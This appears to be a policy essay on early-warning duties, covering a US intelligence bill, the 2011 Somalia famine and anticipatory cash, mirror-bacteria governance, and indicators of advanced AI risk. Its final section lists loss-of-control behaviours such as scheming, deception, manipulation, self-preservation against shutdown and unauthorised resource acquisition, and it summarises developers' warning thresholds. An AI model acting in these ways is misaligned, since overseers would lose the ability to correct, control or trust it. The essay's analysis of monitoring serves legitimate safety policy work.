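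Section 611 of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would create a China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force within 60 days of enactment. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's intelligence chief would lead it. The task force would develop indicators of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, work out what information intelligence agencies need to collect for each, and coordinate their analysis. It could have up to 25 full-time staff, would have to meet at least every three months, and would close after five years.

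This writes Grabo's method into a statute, along with one of its old problems. A single body that coordinates all the analysis could stop agencies from duplicating work and overlooking one another's evidence, but it could also spread a single theory, which the Agranat Commission wanted to prevent. Section 611 requires the task force to report to Congress within 180 days on its own progress, including its budget and its work on common indicators. It does not specify how many indicators must appear before the task force has to issue a warning, or how quickly it must do so.

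Section 620 of the bill comes closer to a duty to warn. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to give Ukraine and NATO members early warning of potential Russian aggression against Ukraine, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The recipients are clear, and "potential" is a low standard of belief, but the director would still decide what counts as potential aggression.

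JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* reports that the committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The committee formally recommended it to the full Senate in August, when the task force was still only a proposal. The House intelligence committee has approved a separate bill, so the two chambers would have to agree on a text. Congress has recently passed its intelligence acts as part of the yearly defence act, and could do so again.

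Congress has already created a third body, the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, through the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The committee covers advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at any intellectual task. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", assess whether adversaries are pursuing artificial general intelligence, and develop defences against its use. The deputy secretary must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

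The secretary of defence had to set the committee up by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that this had happened, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. They also note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members run the armed services and have little time, so they may leave the work to people with less authority.

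Even a well-run committee would produce a forecast on a fixed date. It could list indicators for AI much as Grabo did for war, with test results in place of troop movements, but the law does not require such a list. The law also does not require AI companies to tell the committee what they are building. The committee closes on 31 December 2027. If its members learned in March 2027 that a rival was months away from general intelligence, the section would not oblige them to tell Congress.

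## Famine: Somalia in 2011 and money released by forecasts

Famine forecasters first warned of trouble in Somalia in August 2010, eleven months before the United Nations declared a famine, but nobody had a duty to act on their warnings. Aid donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the seven months before it.

### How forecasters predict a famine

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985. Every four months its analysts forecast hunger over the next eight months. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes their method, which starts from present conditions and adds assumptions about what will change. Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning* lists the main inputs as seasonal weather forecasts, satellite data, livelihoods, markets, nutrition and conflict. From these the analysts estimate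 how much food and income poor households will have, and settle on the most likely outcome.

They also list less likely events that could change the outcome. If one of these has a credible chance of happening and would lead to famine, they declare a "Risk of Famine", even if famine is not probable, according to FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine Guidance* (2021).

Forecasters express the results on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that dates from 2004. Its five phases are minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. An area is in famine when it meets three conditions, which IPC (2024) gives as follows:

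- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Analysts with clear evidence for only two of these can still classify a famine if they judge that the area has probably met the third. Governments and international agencies then decide whether to declare it publicly.

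In a region of 500,000 people, the third condition means 100 deaths a day, or about 3,000 a month. The IPC accepts that many people will have died before anyone declares a famine. A declaration is therefore closer to an incident report than to an early warning, and only forecasts can give donors time to prevent the deaths.

### Somalia from August 2010 to July 2011

In August 2010 the Pacific was cooling, a pattern called La Niña that often brings drought to East Africa. FEWS NET's *La Niña and Food Security in East Africa* (2010) gave the first warning, naming Somalia among the places most at risk if the October to December rains were poor.

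On 26 November the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), a UN body that monitors hunger in Somalia, reported in *Early impact of poor rains seen in Somalia* (2010) that the rains were poor and its August warning had come true. Two million Somalis already depended on aid. By mid-February harvests had failed across the south and centre, and the number in need had risen to 2.4 million, about a third of the population, according to FSNAU's *Special Brief Post Deyr 2010/11 Analysis* (2011).

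On 15 March, FEWS NET's *Below-average March to May rains forecast in the Eastern Horn* (2011) raised the possibility of famine. The forecasters thought the next rains would most likely bring 60% to 80% of the usual amount. In the worst case, which later happened, less than half would fall and parts of southern Somalia could see localised famine. They judged existing aid inadequate and wanted large-scale planning to begin immediately.

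Forecasters issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings over the year, according to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey 2012), a report for the think tank Chatham House. Yet aid agencies did not ask for more money, and donors gave no faster than before. When the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011, the year's appeal for Somalia had raised $309 million. A month later, the appeal had raised $625 million.

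Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five. Somalia had no systematic register of deaths, so the researchers took death rates from household surveys where these existed. For other places and months, they used a statistical model, built on 205 surveys, to estimate death rates based on conditions such as armed conflict, epidemics, the supply of aid and how much cereal a day's wage could buy.

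Checchi and Robinson then ran the model again as if food had stayed affordable and hunger had not caused epidemics. They multiplied the difference between the two death rates by the population to estimate the number of excess deaths. The estimate depends heavily on how this scenario without the emergency is constructed. Two other ways of constructing it, which they trusted less, gave estimates as low as 143,000.

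Excess deaths began in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011, so more than 40,000 people died in May and June alone, before the declaration. The August 2010 warning came eleven months before the declaration but only about two months before the first excess deaths. Anyone who promises a year's notice of a slow disaster therefore has to specify which event the notice will precede by a year.

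### Why the money came late

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and forecasting bodies, and found that donor officials had good career reasons to wait. They could be blamed for wasting money if they funded early aid and the crisis never came, but if they waited and it did come, they shared the blame with every other donor. Early aid that worked earned little credit, because nobody could prove that it had prevented a famine.

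Donors also found the forecasters' information hard to use. One donor told Bailey that February's warning of a possible severe crisis was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors responded to figures for deaths and malnutrition, which the forecasts seldom included. Inside the aid agencies, local staff had to persuade colleagues at a distant headquarters, where it was often unclear who could make the decision. Staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they wrongly believed that an emergency response would push them over budget.

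In Somalia, politics made all this worse. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the famine areas, and American law threatened aid workers with up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, argue that agencies need five things to respond in time: staff on the ground, access to the people in need, money, the capacity to deliver aid, and legal protection. All five were in doubt. Funding for the south and centre had halved since 2008. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) had pulled out in January 2010, after attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups were taking food aid. Al Shabaab then banned it from returning. Agencies thought donors would refuse a larger appeal, so they didn't raise theirs.

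Counter-terrorism policy probably explains much of the delay in Somalia, but it can't explain all of it. The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, which al Shabaab did not control, and early action fell short there too. Some agencies in Kenya simply hoped that the next rains would be better. *A dangerous delay*, a review of the drought by Oxfam and Save the Children, urged donors and agencies to act on forecasts without waiting for certainty. FEWS NET's analysts concluded in *When early warning is not enough* (2012) that preventable emergencies would continue, however good the warnings, until somebody had an incentive to act early. The analysts had an interest in defending their own forecasts, but Bailey, who was outside FEWS NET, reached much the same view.

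### Paying out on a forecast

Seal and Bailey suggested funds that pay out when conditions agreed in advance are met, so agencies would not have to wait for a political decision. Humanitarian organisations now call this anticipatory action. They agree on a forecast threshold, a plan and a sum of money before the danger appears. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the money is released and the plan begins.

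WFP ran such a scheme in Nepal. Before the 2022 monsoon it prepared to pay $117 each to 12,500 vulnerable households along the Karnali river, or about $1.5 million in all. FSN Network's *Evaluation in Action* (2023) lists triggers such as the river's water level or the rainfall over a set period. In October the forecasts reached the trigger three days before severe flooding. WFP sent warnings and began the transfers without first having to launch an appeal or measure the damage.

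WFP and the World Bank had also built a randomised trial into the scheme, giving some households the cash early and others the cash after the flood. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) report results from Nepal and a similar trial in Bangladesh. Households that received cash within days of a flood had better food security and mental wellbeing overall than those that received the same amount months later, so paying quickly increased the benefits as well as bringing them forward. The trials are stronger evidence for paying quickly than for paying before a disaster, although an agreed trigger is one way to pay quickly.

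In Bangladesh in July 2020, WFP sent $53 payments that reached about 145,000 people before the worst of the flooding, 100 days sooner than its flood aid the year before, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. The flood rose so fast that WFP could not pay everyone, so *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) was able to compare households that received the money with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating, and more likely to evacuate themselves and their livestock. *The Importance of Being Early*, a 2024 version of the study, found that recipients were still better off three months later. But the payments were not randomly assigned, and the comparison was with households that got no cash at all, so some of the benefit may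 have come from the money rather than its timing.

The clearest evidence on whether earlier payments help comes from northeast Nigeria, where Burke, Balana and Clingain, in *Acting before disaster strikes*, compared households randomly assigned to receive cash either before a flood or after its peak. Those paid beforehand took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and resorted less often to harmful ways of coping.

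All these schemes dealt with floods, which arrive within days and show up on river gauges. Famines take months to develop and often result partly from war. An automatic payment in March 2011 would have given agencies in Somalia money, but would not have lifted al Shabaab's bans or protected aid workers from prosecution.

### When the forecast is wrong

One objection to automatic payments is that some will go out for disasters that never happen. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this occurs, so the best available evidence is on how accurate the forecasts are and how much it costs to act on them.

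*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared forecasts since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen with FEWS NET's own later assessments. The forecasts gave the right phase 78% of the time, while predicting no change would have been right 76% of the time. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon but only 57% in Somalia, where the weather and the fighting are harder to predict. Some errors were false alarms, such as the mid-2020 forecasts that Covid-19 would cause emergency levels of hunger in parts of Yemen and Sudan.

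A rule that always predicts "no change" scores only two points below the forecasts, mainly because most places stay in the same phase from one report to the next, but it can never provide a warning. A forecast, like an auditor's warning, can also look wrong because people acted on it. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied IPC assessments, said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates severity of food insecurity* that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". Her team found that the assessments tended to understate hunger.

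The number of false alarms donors can afford depends on how much money early action saves. Bailey cites estimates that in Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action against a drought would cost $85 million and a late emergency response $257 million. If early action makes the late response unnecessary, it costs less on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 85/257, or about 33%. In southern Ethiopia, where the estimates are $209 million and $1,614 million, the threshold is about 13%.

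Donors could therefore pay for two false alarms for every real crisis in Wajir, and between six and seven in southern Ethiopia, before early action cost more than waiting. (Bailey's own figures are three and eight, because he does not count the cost of acting early when the crisis is real.) The calculation optimistically assumes that early action would remove the need for any emergency response, but it also puts no value on the lives saved.

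A false alarm is also less wasteful if the response is useful anyway. A poor family on a flood plain can still use $117 in a year without a flood. Bailey recommends starting with such "no regret" measures and releasing larger sums as the forecast becomes more certain, an approach that would also suit a one-year duty. However, WFP acknowledges that acting before a disaster can make it harder to target the right people.

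### A warning system with one funder

FEWS NET depends on the US government. In early 2025 President Donald Trump froze foreign aid, and the system's website and data went offline. Its contract had cost USAID about $64 million the year before, Michigan Public (2025) reported, while the United States was spending around $15 billion a year on humanitarian aid. FEWS NET resumed work in early May, according to its *Global Food Security Update* (2025). The recovery was gradual, and NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) puts the suspension at six months. USAID has since closed, and the State Department has taken over from it.

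FEWS NET's reporting had another gap in the summer of 2026. In early August Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now leads the charity Refugees International, looked for its reports on Somalia and found nothing recent, although about 6.5 million Somalis were short of food. FEWS NET also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August outlook. The United States had cut aid to all three, and Konyndyk suspected that officials did not want their own system to record the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised that reports on the three countries would resume in September.

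Konyndyk's suspicion is unproven, but the government that pays for the forecasts has a conflict of interest, because they would reveal the effects of its own aid cuts. Other systems fill only some of the gaps. The World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark* estimates that one in three people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring in 2025.

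FEWS NET was still publishing in November 2026, when it forecast emergency levels of hunger in parts of northern Ethiopia from February, according to Mereja Media's *FEWS NET warns drought and war could push parts of Tigray* (2026). Later that month, two UN agencies found that the risk of famine had receded in Somalia but remained in parts of Sudan and South Sudan. The agencies are planning anticipatory action for 9 million people threatened by El Niño, the warm counterpart of La Niña. But funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of greatest concern fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, according to allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026).

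## Mirror bacteria: researchers warn of a danger that does not exist yet

Nobody has ever made mirror bacteria, so the biologists who warned about them in December 2024 had no past cases to study, whereas famine forecasters can learn from decades of failed rains and poor harvests. The biologists thought it would take at least ten more years to make them, so they gave far more than twelve months' notice. It is much less clear who would give the next warning once somebody came close to succeeding.

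### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the building blocks of its proteins are left-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution could not reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

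Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body breaks these down slowly and often fails to react to them, which could make them good medicines. The same properties would be dangerous in something that could reproduce. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it, and most antibiotics would probably fail.

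Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. New drugs or resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world. The paper gives no probability for these outcomes. Hunt (2024) reported in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* that Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist and co-author of the paper, thought the chance of something bad happening was low but the consequences "really awful".

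### Who signed the warning, and what they asked for

The paper's 38 authors came from nine countries and included Craig Venter, who helped sequence the human genome, and the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up the year before. Most of the authors had begun as sceptics. Those who had hoped to build mirror cells were arguing against their own research interests, unlike the British naval chief who blamed the Ten Year Rule, and this makes their warning more credible.

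Scientists had raised the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but nobody studied it thoroughly for decades. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That same year the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity problems that included mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

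Adamala and colleagues asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research with that goal barred, and they wanted funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it. They also recommended preventing two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins. They recommended considering a system to monitor purchases of certain mirror components. They wanted no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for medicine.

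The researchers think the ability to create mirror bacteria is at least a decade away. Developing it sooner would require a coordinated effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Ireland (2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years in *Danger in the mirror*. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) thought focus and money might shorten the time to less than ten years.

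The ten-year estimate has not shortened as time has passed. In February 2026 WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) still put the capability at least a decade away, and so did the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers in March. If the original minimum was right, less than nine years remained by then. Progress may have been slower than expected, but WHO seems to have repeated the old estimate without making a new one. Britain's Ten Year Rule had the same defect after 1928, when its assumption of ten years without a major war began to renew automatically.

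### From warning to policy

In January 2025 Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, held a meeting of experts. Their notes, the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), call for a clear line between mirror components, such as single proteins, and anything that can reproduce itself. The notes are not government policy. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in *Science* that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Participants at the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference signed a similar appeal, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

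Several American funders have ruled out funding work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. When Ireland looked in early 2026, he found no sign of a moratorium by the major scientific bodies. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told him this was disappointing because a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

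More advice followed, but none of it has the force of law. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to agree on red lines. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four chairs include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute, is preparing recommendations for governments. Scientists and regulators met again in Singapore on 28 September, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

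The warning may still have changed what scientists do. According to Ireland, its authors believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and earlier projects have shrunk or ended. But they cannot check every laboratory. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues cautioned in a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), that some scientists might pursue the work anyway, because they reject the warning or think they can control the risks.

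### Doubts about the danger and the limits

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". His laboratory is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, so he has unusual expertise, but strict limits could also restrict his own work. His claim is about how soon mirror organisms could be made, and it does not show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless.

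The argument about immunity is less settled. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out that some ordinary bacteria have coatings made of mirror-form amino acids. Animals can make antibodies against these coatings, so the immune system would not be completely defenceless against mirror bacteria. But other immune responses would probably fail, and the two microbiologists would not want to rely on antibodies alone. They conclude that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

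They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist undetected, in which case the natural world may be able to cope with them. They have no evidence for this, and most scientists think mirror life doesn't exist.

At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, some participants thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, while others wanted research to narrow the disagreement about the risk, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Fady's centre has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making one, including tests of whether immune systems would recognise mirror bacteria. These experiments look worthwhile, because the case for strict limits depends heavily on their results.

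Scientists disagree more about how far the limits should reach. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) argue for stages at which people would stop and weigh the next step, instead of a simple debate about a ban. Two of the five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the warning. A RAND scientist replied in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that pauses for discussion would not be enough. He argued that people who want to cause a catastrophe could not make mirror organisms unless legitimate scientists had first done most of the work, so the rules should stop that work well before anyone can make one, even if that means giving up some useful medicines.

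This matters most for the mirror ribosome. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he accepts that it could simplify the manufacture of mirror drugs, and he might tolerate it if nobody ever put it into a cell. The lawyer Alta Charo, who spoke at the workshop, objected to moratoria without stated conditions for ending them, arguing that they amount to prohibition. The recommendation in *Science* did include a condition, compelling evidence of safety, but did not specify what evidence would count.

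### What would make the danger acute within a year

The "means" reading suits engineered organisms better. Under it, the risk becomes acute when a mirror cell that can reproduce exists. But a report made then would describe an incident that had already happened, and Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

A one-year trigger would therefore have to be an earlier step. Public policy papers list a mirror ribosome, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins as broad candidates. The WHO notes that some scientists already treat making a mirror ribosome as a red line. Nobody knows how long the work would take after any of these steps. Participants at the Washington workshop thought major obstacles might remain even after a mirror ribosome was made.

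Suppose the first mirror cell would arrive between six months and ten and a half years after a given milestone, with every date in that range equally likely. The chance of it arriving within twelve months of the milestone would be only 5%, so nobody would have to report the milestone under a duty that applied only when the final step was "probable" within a year. Requiring a report of the milestone itself would solve this, although 19 times out of 20 the report would come more than a year before the cell. Reporting that early would do little harm here, because the main response is to stop the work, and officials can do that as easily five years ahead as one.

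Changes outside the laboratory could also bring mirror bacteria closer. A government might fund a programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project, or cheaper methods might let more people do the work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* names AI, alongside synthetic biology, as bringing mirror life closer. An estimate made in 2024 therefore needs regular revision, even if no laboratory reports a milestone.

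Kalra and colleagues doubt that watching for such changes will be enough. They see "few reliable early warning signs" and recommend persuading all countries, especially China, not to attempt mirror life at all. This is a good argument against relying on a warning duty alone. But they also recommend monitoring and verification, which require somebody to report when a laboratory breaks an agreement.

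### Who would know first, and who must report

The researchers would know first, followed by their institution. A funder might learn of the aim even earlier, because applicants have to describe their goals. In the American grants of 2019, the stated aim was to build mirror cells. Suppliers might notice unusual orders, which is why Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring some orders. A secret state programme could avoid outside funders, and its staff might be the only people able to report it.

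Journals would usually learn too late, after the work was done. In 2011 two laboratories made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government found out only when the laboratories submitted their papers, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalled at the workshop.

No known law requires any of these people to report a milestone towards mirror life. General rules on biological research may cover some of the work, but they fit it badly. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a study of artificial cells in general, found that American oversight is fragmented. The rules that apply can depend on whether a cell contains genetic material or can reproduce, and agencies may not share what they learn. Funders can impose conditions, but only on those they fund.

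International law has similar gaps. Countries have to notify the WHO of an outbreak only after an event has occurred. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing biological weapons but permits peaceful research, so a laboratory that wanted mirror bacteria to make medicines could argue that the ban did not apply. The treaty has no formal verification system. Its members are supposed to exchange information every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, but this is only a political commitment and would produce a periodic assessment at best.

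Governments are negotiating improvements before the treaty's next review conference in 2027. The chair of the talks submitted the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for a session in December 2025, but governments were still negotiating in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes progress that month on a body to review new science, including on its annual reports to member states and a longer compilation for each review conference. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any member state can block a decision.

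Such a body could put mirror life on governments' agenda every year, but a yearly report would not oblige a country to tell the others promptly if one of its laboratories made a mirror ribosome. Ireland also mentions banning mirror cells under the treaty itself. That would remove the argument about peaceful purposes, but without inspections or a duty to report, governments would have little way of knowing whether others were complying.

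### Warnings that could help someone do harm

The bird-flu papers could have served as instructions for making a dangerous virus, so the US government asked its biosecurity advisers, who then included Imperiale, what to do about them. The advisers first recommended publishing the main finding but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. After the authors revised the papers, the advisers supported publishing both. Restricting the details was difficult because the results were already written up and other scientists had legitimate uses for them.

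The mirror-life group published its warning openly, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. This was probably the right choice in 2024, because the people most likely to make a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists, and a secret warning could not have reached all of them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* also says it was sensible to raise the alarm early, while there was time to change course.

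A first public warning can reduce the total risk while a later one increases it. Suppose that without a warning there is a 5% chance that well-meaning scientists will create a mirror bacterium within thirty years, and a 0.2% chance that someone will create one to cause harm. A public warning cuts the first figure to 1% but doubles the second to 0.4%, so the total falls from 5.2% to 1.4%. A second, more detailed publication has few well-meaning scientists left to persuade. If it cuts the first figure only to 0.9% and doubles the second again to 0.8%, the total rises to 1.7%.

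A report made under a one-year duty would be more like the second publication than the first. It would come from people close to succeeding, and it might describe methods that work. The full version should therefore go to a few officials and scientists who can assess it.

Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy both unworkable and destabilising, since the materials and skills are spread around the world and a rival government might mistake a hidden report for evidence of a weapons programme. As a compromise, the government could announce that a laboratory had reached a milestone and stopped, but keep the method confidential. Other countries might still want proof that the work had ended, which inspectors could probably provide without publishing the method.

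## Advanced AI: measurements that could give a year's notice

Biologists believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, whereas several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. These companies constantly measure their progress, so there are many possible indicators, but it is hard to know which of them would change a full year before the risk became acute. Much of the work on warning signs concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is doing serious harm.

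### Milestones that lead to many others

*Artificial Canaries*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries", for AI. Researchers first name the event they want to be warned about, such as AI that can do most human work. They then ask experts which milestones might lead to it, and draw an arrow from each milestone to the others it would make possible. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the best canaries, because reaching one of them opens several routes at once.

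Suppose the experts think that a reliable memory would let an AI agent run long experiments, manage other agents and learn a job through practice, while better image recognition would lead only to better robots. A regulator who could watch only one of the two should watch memory, because it would lead to three developments instead of one.

The method depends on experts drawing the right arrows. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an earlier article that suggested three canaries without mapping them: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous cars, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Chatbots were answering complex questions within about three years, long before cars could drive themselves everywhere. Anyone who had relied on fully autonomous cars as the warning sign would have missed most of the progress in AI since then.

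A map of milestones also shows only the order of the steps, so the experts would still have to estimate how long each one takes. Biologists cannot yet do this for the steps between a mirror ribosome and a mirror cell.

### Signs that people are losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted the lists of indicators that intelligence analysts use to warn of war. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

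- scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission, for example by copying data or gaining access to restricted systems
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in situations that training did not cover
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

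They then rank the evidence on a scale.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Cases in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
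| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use. That would put the world at level 2 or higher. The start of level 4 is harder to identify because they do not make clear whether it requires all four of its conditions or just one. A single agent that lied, hid the lie and damaged a company's files might meet three of them without being part of anything widespread.

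The scale measures how serious past behaviour has been, with no set time between levels. Level 3 might come five years or five weeks before level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, in which case the middle levels would give useful notice. Those levels would give very little notice if control were lost suddenly.

The number of incidents also grows with use. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and each agent behaves as well as before, the number of incidents will rise tenfold. A regulator would need the rate of incidents per million hours of work to tell whether a model is more dangerous or just more widely used.

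### Alert thresholds inside the companies

Developers set their own warning thresholds below the capability levels they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind introduced "early warning evaluations" in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The framework defined critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. A model that passed an early warning evaluation had not reached such a level, but might do so before the company tested again. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in refining a trained model. The alert therefore covered one testing interval, probably a few months.

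Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used a similar margin. The company would test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and it designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the compute at which it expected danger. If the danger begins at 100 units, the tests should give a warning from about 17. If a test at 16 units finds nothing, the next comes at 64, which is above the warning level and still below 100.

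This margin is an amount of compute, so the notice it gives depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows tenfold a year, a developer warned at 17 units would have about nine months, while one warned at 64 units would have just over two months.

Both companies have rewritten their policies since. Anthropic now also has a threshold for the speed of its own research, which is met when AI speeds up the work enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which develop better ones in turn.) The threshold is based on the current pace of research, so how much notice it gives depends on how that pace changes afterwards.

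Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, one test for critical self-improvement was whether AI had cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept it there for several months. OpenAI called this a lagging indicator. Waiting several months to confirm it would use up much of a year's notice.

None of these thresholds was designed to give twelve months' warning. That is reasonable for a company deciding which safeguards its next model needs, but a legislature or a foreign government would need longer to respond.

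### How far below the danger to set the trigger

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's "time horizon", or task length, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour task length usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

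Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months, which means growth by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. The yearly factor is 2 to the power of 12/d, where d is the doubling time in months.

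A trigger meant to give a year's notice therefore has to be set at about a tenth of the feared level. If a regulator fears AI that can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the trigger would have to be set at about 200 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in twelve months | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 610 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 200 hours |
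| 1.8 months | 100 times | about 20 hours |

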